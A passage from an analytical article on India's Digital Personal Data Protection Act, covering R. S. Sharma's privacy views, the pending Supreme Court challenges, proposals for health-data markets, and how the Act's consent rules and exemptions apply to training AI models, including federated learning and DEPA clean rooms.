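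According to Betwa Sharma's interview, the government defended the Act in Parliament as a way to give people control over data held by large companies, and the attorney general sees no conflict with the right to information. The government's better argument is the Press Information Bureau's point about disclosure in the public interest, which section 8(2) of the Right to Information Act still allows because the amendment did not change it. The practical loss is that officials no longer need grounds to treat a record as private. They can now withhold it because it is personal, unless they choose to weigh the public interest.

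### The Supreme Court cases

*'Some Creases To Be Ironed Out,' Supreme Court Refers Pleas* (Jain, 2026) reported that on 16 February 2026 the court asked the government to respond to the petitions, refused to suspend the Act and referred the matter to a larger bench. Yet three judges were still hearing it in August and October. One of the issues listed in Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026) is whether the exemptions facilitate a surveillance regime.

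At the hearing on 7 August, the judges focused on the right to information. Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether Parliament could prohibit disclosure outright or had to take a proportionate approach. The petitioners added that the Act covers only digital data, while the amendment also blocks access to paper files. Fox Mandal reports that the government had not yet filed its written answer.

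The petitioners want different things. The Digital News Publishers Association, whose 21 members include companies owned by the Ambani and Adani groups, objects that the Act has no exemption for journalism. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, wants the old disclosure rule back for every citizen. Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan, a workers' and farmers' group, has asked the court to restore that rule with effect from 13 November 2025, according to Metro Vaartha's *Supreme Court o DPDPA 2023*. The court could give the publishers an exemption for journalism without helping a villager who has a question about PM-Kisan.

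On 27 October the court again declined to suspend the law without hearing the government, but asked the government to respond to the request for a stay. *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* (Roy and Chatterjee, 2026) gives 17 November as the next court date. No ruling on the merits was known by early December.

### Harm or control

Much of the dispute between Sharma and his critics is about when a person has lost privacy. His dare implied that a disclosure matters only if harm follows. His critics hold that people lose privacy once others can obtain or use their data without their agreement, even if no harm follows.

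The 2019 bill's definition of harm included humiliation and discriminatory treatment. The 2022 draft, according to ThePrint, limited it to identity theft, harassment, bodily injury and certain financial losses. The Act does not define harm. It treats unauthorised processing as a breach if it compromises the confidentiality of the data, even when nobody can show an injury. By that definition, the CoWIN leak was a breach as soon as the bot answered a query.

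Sharma's test has some merit, because most people's phone numbers are known to dozens of others and a regulator that treated every disclosure as equally serious would waste its time. The Act makes some allowance for this by reserving penalties for "significant" breaches, though the petitioners complain that it never defines the word. Harm is a sensible guide to the size of a penalty but a much worse test of whether anything went wrong, because it can take years to appear. The false PM-Kisan registration came to light more than two years after the dare, and even the 2022 draft's short list of harms included identity theft.

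Sharma did not apply the harm test consistently either. In the same month as the dare, he told companies that privacy meant the user's control over personal data. The two positions are partly compatible, because he exercised that control when he chose to publish his Aadhaar number. But he did not choose to publish his address in 2018 or his vaccination record in 2023.

The harm test works worst against the state. A victim of bank theft can at least point to the missing money, but a person may never learn that an exempt agency has searched their records, and Rule 23(2) can bar the company that supplied the records from disclosing it.

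## Data protection law and the training of AI systems

Sharma is not known to have said how the DPDP Act applies to the training of AI systems. His clearest statement about AI in general came in a 2018 interview, when he was chairman of TRAI. Asked what challenges new technologies would bring, he called for more research on AI safety and for encoding fairness, law and values in AI. He did not say whose values he meant or where developers should get their data.

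According to TelecomTalk, Sharma told the news agency PTI while at TRAI that apps should collect only the data they need, as Aadhaar does. That principle is hard to apply to model training, because developers often cannot tell in advance which data will be useful.

TRAI made its proposals on AI after Sharma left in 2020, so they are not evidence of his views. In July 2023 it urged the government to set up a regulatory framework for AI (Vipra, 2025, *Towards AI sovereignty*). In October 2026 it published draft guidelines for telecom companies, which Rai (2026) discusses in *TRAI & AI*.

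### Sharma's case for selling health data

Sharma came closest to the subject of training data in *Critical gaps in Health Information*, an April 2025 Indian Express column that he apparently wrote with a co-author. He defended its argument in *How Blockchain Can Unify India's Health Data And Improve Research*, an interview The Core published around May 2025.

Sharma's column argues that AI researchers lack large datasets for training diagnostic models because many Indians see doctors at small private clinics, which have little reason to keep digital records. During a consultation, neither the doctor nor the patient is thinking about what the data might later be worth. Sharma proposes letting patients sell access to their records. Patients would then choose clinics that keep good records, and clinics would digitise to attract them.

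The column argues that people should be able to treat their data as property, "held or sold at will". It blames a "mistaken prejudice" borrowed from the West for placing a "nebulous sense of privacy" above economic rights. In 2018, TRAI under Sharma took a more cautious view of ownership, ruling out a complete transfer of a person's rights.

The Srikrishna committee had rejected ownership because it feared that companies would routinely make the sale of personal data a condition of service, and that people who sold their data would lose all rights over it, as The Wire's *Why the Srikrishna Committee Rejected Ownership of Data* explains. Sharma's proposal in the interview is milder than "sold at will" suggests. Patients would consent to share their data with someone who paid them, and researchers could receive it in anonymised form.

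In *Data and privacy*, the economist Reetika Khera (2026) objects to the very existence of a market in personal data, though she is not replying to Sharma. She argues that such a market turns privacy into a right that people can trade away. She applies a test from the philosopher Debra Satz, who calls a market "noxious" when sellers are desperate or poorly informed, or when it does extreme harm to individuals or society. Khera cites reports of people who had to sign a consent to data sharing to receive welfare benefits. She adds that people who trade their own data can expose others. For example, a family history in a medical record describes relatives who have not consented.

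Sharma's best argument is that other people already profit from patients' data. American hospitals can sell de-identified records without giving patients a share. American patients can direct a provider to send an electronic copy of their records to someone they choose, so the column overstates its case in claiming that they have no right to make their records available to a third party. But its complaint about money is fair, and the DPDP Act does not fix the problem in India. Anonymous data falls outside the Act, so a hospital that has lawfully anonymised its records can sell them without paying the patients. Anonymisation, which Sharma offers as a safeguard, would therefore weaken patients' claim to payment. He has not discussed this effect, although he did ask for policy guidelines on how patients could monetise their data.

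IIT Kanpur's *UP Digital Health Stack* describes a planned exchange, similar to Sharma's market, in which model builders would bid for records with particular diagnostic features. Patients would sell access for specific purposes, keep control of the data and allow no copies. Sharma is a visiting professor at the institute, but that does not show that he designed the exchange. The exchange would answer part of the Srikrishna committee's objection, since patients would not give up their rights for good. It would do less to protect patients who need the money. Bidders would probably pay most for records of rare conditions, and patients with those conditions are often the easiest to identify.

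### What the Act requires of developers

The Act does not mention AI, but training a model on personal data is a form of automated processing. From May 2027, a developer will need consent or another ground in the Act, unless an exemption applies. The Rules also require significant data fiduciaries to check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

Consent covers only the stated purpose, so a clinic whose notice mentions only treatment cannot rely on that consent to train a commercial model. The clinic could ask for separate consent to training. A vaguer purpose such as "improving our services" is open to dispute, because the Act requires consent to be specific but does not say how specific.

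Section 3(c)(ii) excludes from the Act personal data that the person concerned has made public, and data that someone else has made public under a legal obligation. Under the Act, a developer who scrapes such data needs no consent and has no duty to erase it. The exclusion does not cover a leaked database or gossip that a neighbour posts online. A developer who scrapes millions of pages will struggle to distinguish excluded data from data the Act still covers.

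Section 17(2)(b) exempts processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics. The developer must not use the personal data to make a decision about a specific person, and must follow standards in the Rules, which include using no more data than necessary, keeping it no longer than necessary and securing it. The Act does not define research or limit it to universities. A company could argue that developing a new model is research, though a critic could reply that preparing a product for sale is ordinary business. Because the processing must be necessary, a developer who could do the same work with anonymised data would have a weak claim to the exemption.

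The Act is least clear about what happens after training. When someone withdraws consent, the data fiduciary must normally erase their data, but earlier processing remains lawful. Developers can argue that this protects a finished model, which consists of numerical weights rather than files about people. But models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them. If a model can output someone's phone number, the model's owner arguably still holds that person's data.

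The counterargument is convincing for a chatbot that repeats private details, but much less so for a system trained on thousands of eye scans to detect cataracts. The remedies are also imperfect. Retraining without the person's data is the most reliable but can be very expensive. "Machine unlearning" adjusts a model to reduce the influence of particular data, but it is hard to prove that none remains. A filter can block a phone number from the output while leaving it in the weights. The Data Protection Board or the courts will have to decide how much the Act requires.

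### A post, a phone record and a hospital file

These provisions work differently for three kinds of data. TRAI's principle is that companies are only custodians of users' data. Sharma has not applied this principle to AI training, so its results in these cases are an extrapolation and not his opinion.

Suppose a woman writes in a public post that she and her brother, whom she names, have diabetes. The Act lets a developer use what she disclosed about herself, even though it concerns her health. Her brother did not publish his own diagnosis, so the exclusion does not appear to cover it. It is also unclear whether a post counts as public if only her followers can see it, or if she deletes it before the developer collects it. The custodian principle is much stricter than the Act. Under it, the platform would need her permission before licensing the post for training, and a scraper that copied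 the post would have no more right to use it than the platform.

A telecom customer's usage records are not public, so a phone company generally needs consent to train AI on them, unless it can anonymise them or use the research exemption. The hardest question is which uses fall within the purpose for which the records were collected. A model that blocks spam calls is arguably part of the service the customer signed up for, but one that rates the customer's creditworthiness for a lender is not. Under the custodian principle, the company could use the records to run the network and send bills, but would have to ask the customer before using them for anything else. TRAI also opposed cutting off people who refused blanket consent, so a customer who declined AI training would keep the phone line.

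TRAI's current proposals deal mainly with responsibility for AI systems. It wants telecom companies to answer for failures of the AI they use, including AI they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). That would help customers harmed by a faulty system, but would not by itself give them a say over training. Many customers may want such a say. In a LocalCircles survey, 58% of people were uneasy about companies analysing their calls and data, the Hindi newspaper Patrika reported in December 2026.

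For hospital records, the research exemption matters most. A hospital could probably use old eye scans to develop a cataract detector without asking each patient again, provided it followed the standards. The exemption would be open to dispute if the hospital sold the detector or used it to examine the same patients. On a literal reading, examining the same patients is allowed, because any decision about them would rest on a new scan. Other health rules might still apply. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026) explains that India has no single law for digital health and regulates each activity according to its function.

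The custodian principle would require the hospital to ask patients for consent. According to a Press Information Bureau (PIB) document, the government's National Health Authority and IIT Kanpur agreed in September 2024 to build a consent system for research and a platform for federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own computers and sends back only the updated weights.

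The two bodies' platform, BODH, launched in February 2026. It lets developers train models on site without seeing raw patient data, according to Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit*. Sharma had defended a similarly decentralised design for patients' records in *Health ID*, an October 2021 column in Business Standard. In January 2026 he spoke at an event about the institute's federated platform. ANI's *Policy leaders, innovators deliberate future of responsible health AI* (2026) reports only that he praised digital public infrastructure as a basis for secure health data.

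Keeping the scans in the hospital reduces the risk of a leak but does not settle the question of consent, because the hospital still processes personal data when it trains a model on its own computers. IIT Kanpur's director, Manindra Agrawal, also goes too far in claiming that sending back only weights ensures "total privacy," since weights can sometimes reveal details of the training data.

### DEPA for AI training

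The original DEPA moves one person's data for one purpose, but training a model may require records from thousands of people and several institutions. The think tank iSPIRT has proposed a version for this use, called DEPA for Training. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East credits iSPIRT with India Stack, the group of public digital systems that includes Aadhaar and UPI. iSPIRT's co-founder Sharad Sharma is a different person from R. S. Sharma.

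The proposal works roughly as follows:

1. Hospitals, banks or other data providers remove identifying details from their datasets and encrypt them.
2. A developer chooses the datasets it wants and signs an electronic contract with the providers. The contract sets the permitted use and the limits on what the model may reveal.
3. The developer sends its training code to a "confidential clean room", a computing environment that uses special hardware to keep the data hidden even from the people operating it.
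4. The clean room proves that it is running the agreed code, and the providers then release the keys to the data.
5. Training takes place inside the clean room. The software can add statistical noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person.
6. The developer receives the trained model but never gets the data.

A contract between a hospital and a developer does not replace the patient's consent where the Act requires it. The hospital also has to process identifiable records to remove the names from them. Calling the system an extension of consent-based sharing is slightly misleading, because institutions make most of the decisions and a patient has no obvious point at which to refuse. Adding enough noise to protect privacy strongly can also make a model less accurate, especially for small groups of patients.

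iSPIRT has published working code but described it as unfinished and unsuitable for production. Neither the Act nor the Rules require developers to use the system. It has a place in a larger plan, however. Tech Policy Press' *Amid Global AI Race, India's Potential to Master the Art of Data* presents data exchange as the third pillar of India's digital public infrastructure and asks whether India can avoid the opaque data collection of companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

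Critics have mostly addressed this larger plan. Gateway House, a foreign policy think tank, sees value in using data from public digital systems for Indian AI research, but notes that the systems did not necessarily collect it for that purpose. A clean room does not solve that problem, because it can stop a developer from copying a patient's file but the patient may still object to the file being used to train a model.

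### Data for Indian developers

Supporters of wider access to data have a strong medical argument, because a model trained mostly on data from foreign patients may make more mistakes with Indian ones. At the January 2026 event, the head of the National Health Authority, Sunil Kumar Barnwal, said that developers must test AI systems on diverse, population-scale data before deploying them. A December 2025 white paper from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (2025) makes wide access to AI infrastructure a policy priority and lists high-quality datasets among the resources developers need.

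In Business Today's *Need for regulatory framework in today's AI-driven data ecosystems* (2025), Shashi Shekhar Vempati, a former head of India's public broadcaster, proposed a national movement to get people to donate data so that AI models reflect India. Sharma would have patients paid instead. Payment gives patients a reason to take part, but an auction favours the richest bidders, who may well be large foreign companies. Donation is cheaper for a small Indian developer, but patients would be giving away something a company may later sell.

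The digital rights group SFLC.in is sceptical of joining AI to public infrastructure. Its response to the white paper, *DPI*, calls that infrastructure a "pipe dream" for inclusion and sovereignty. Khera objects even to a well-run system, because she regards privacy as a right that democratic citizenship requires and thinks some markets should be banned even if the ban is inefficient. On scraping, Law and Other Things considers the Act's exclusion for public data far too broad.

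The case for open access is weaker for scraping than for medical research. Section 3(c)(ii) gives Indian developers no advantage over foreign ones, since anyone can collect public posts and the largest companies can collect the most. Limits on scraping, such as a duty to respect deletions, would therefore not single out Indian developers, although small firms might find compliance harder. Indian developers can gain an advantage only from data their rivals cannot scrape, such as hospital records, and patients have the most to lose if those records are misused.
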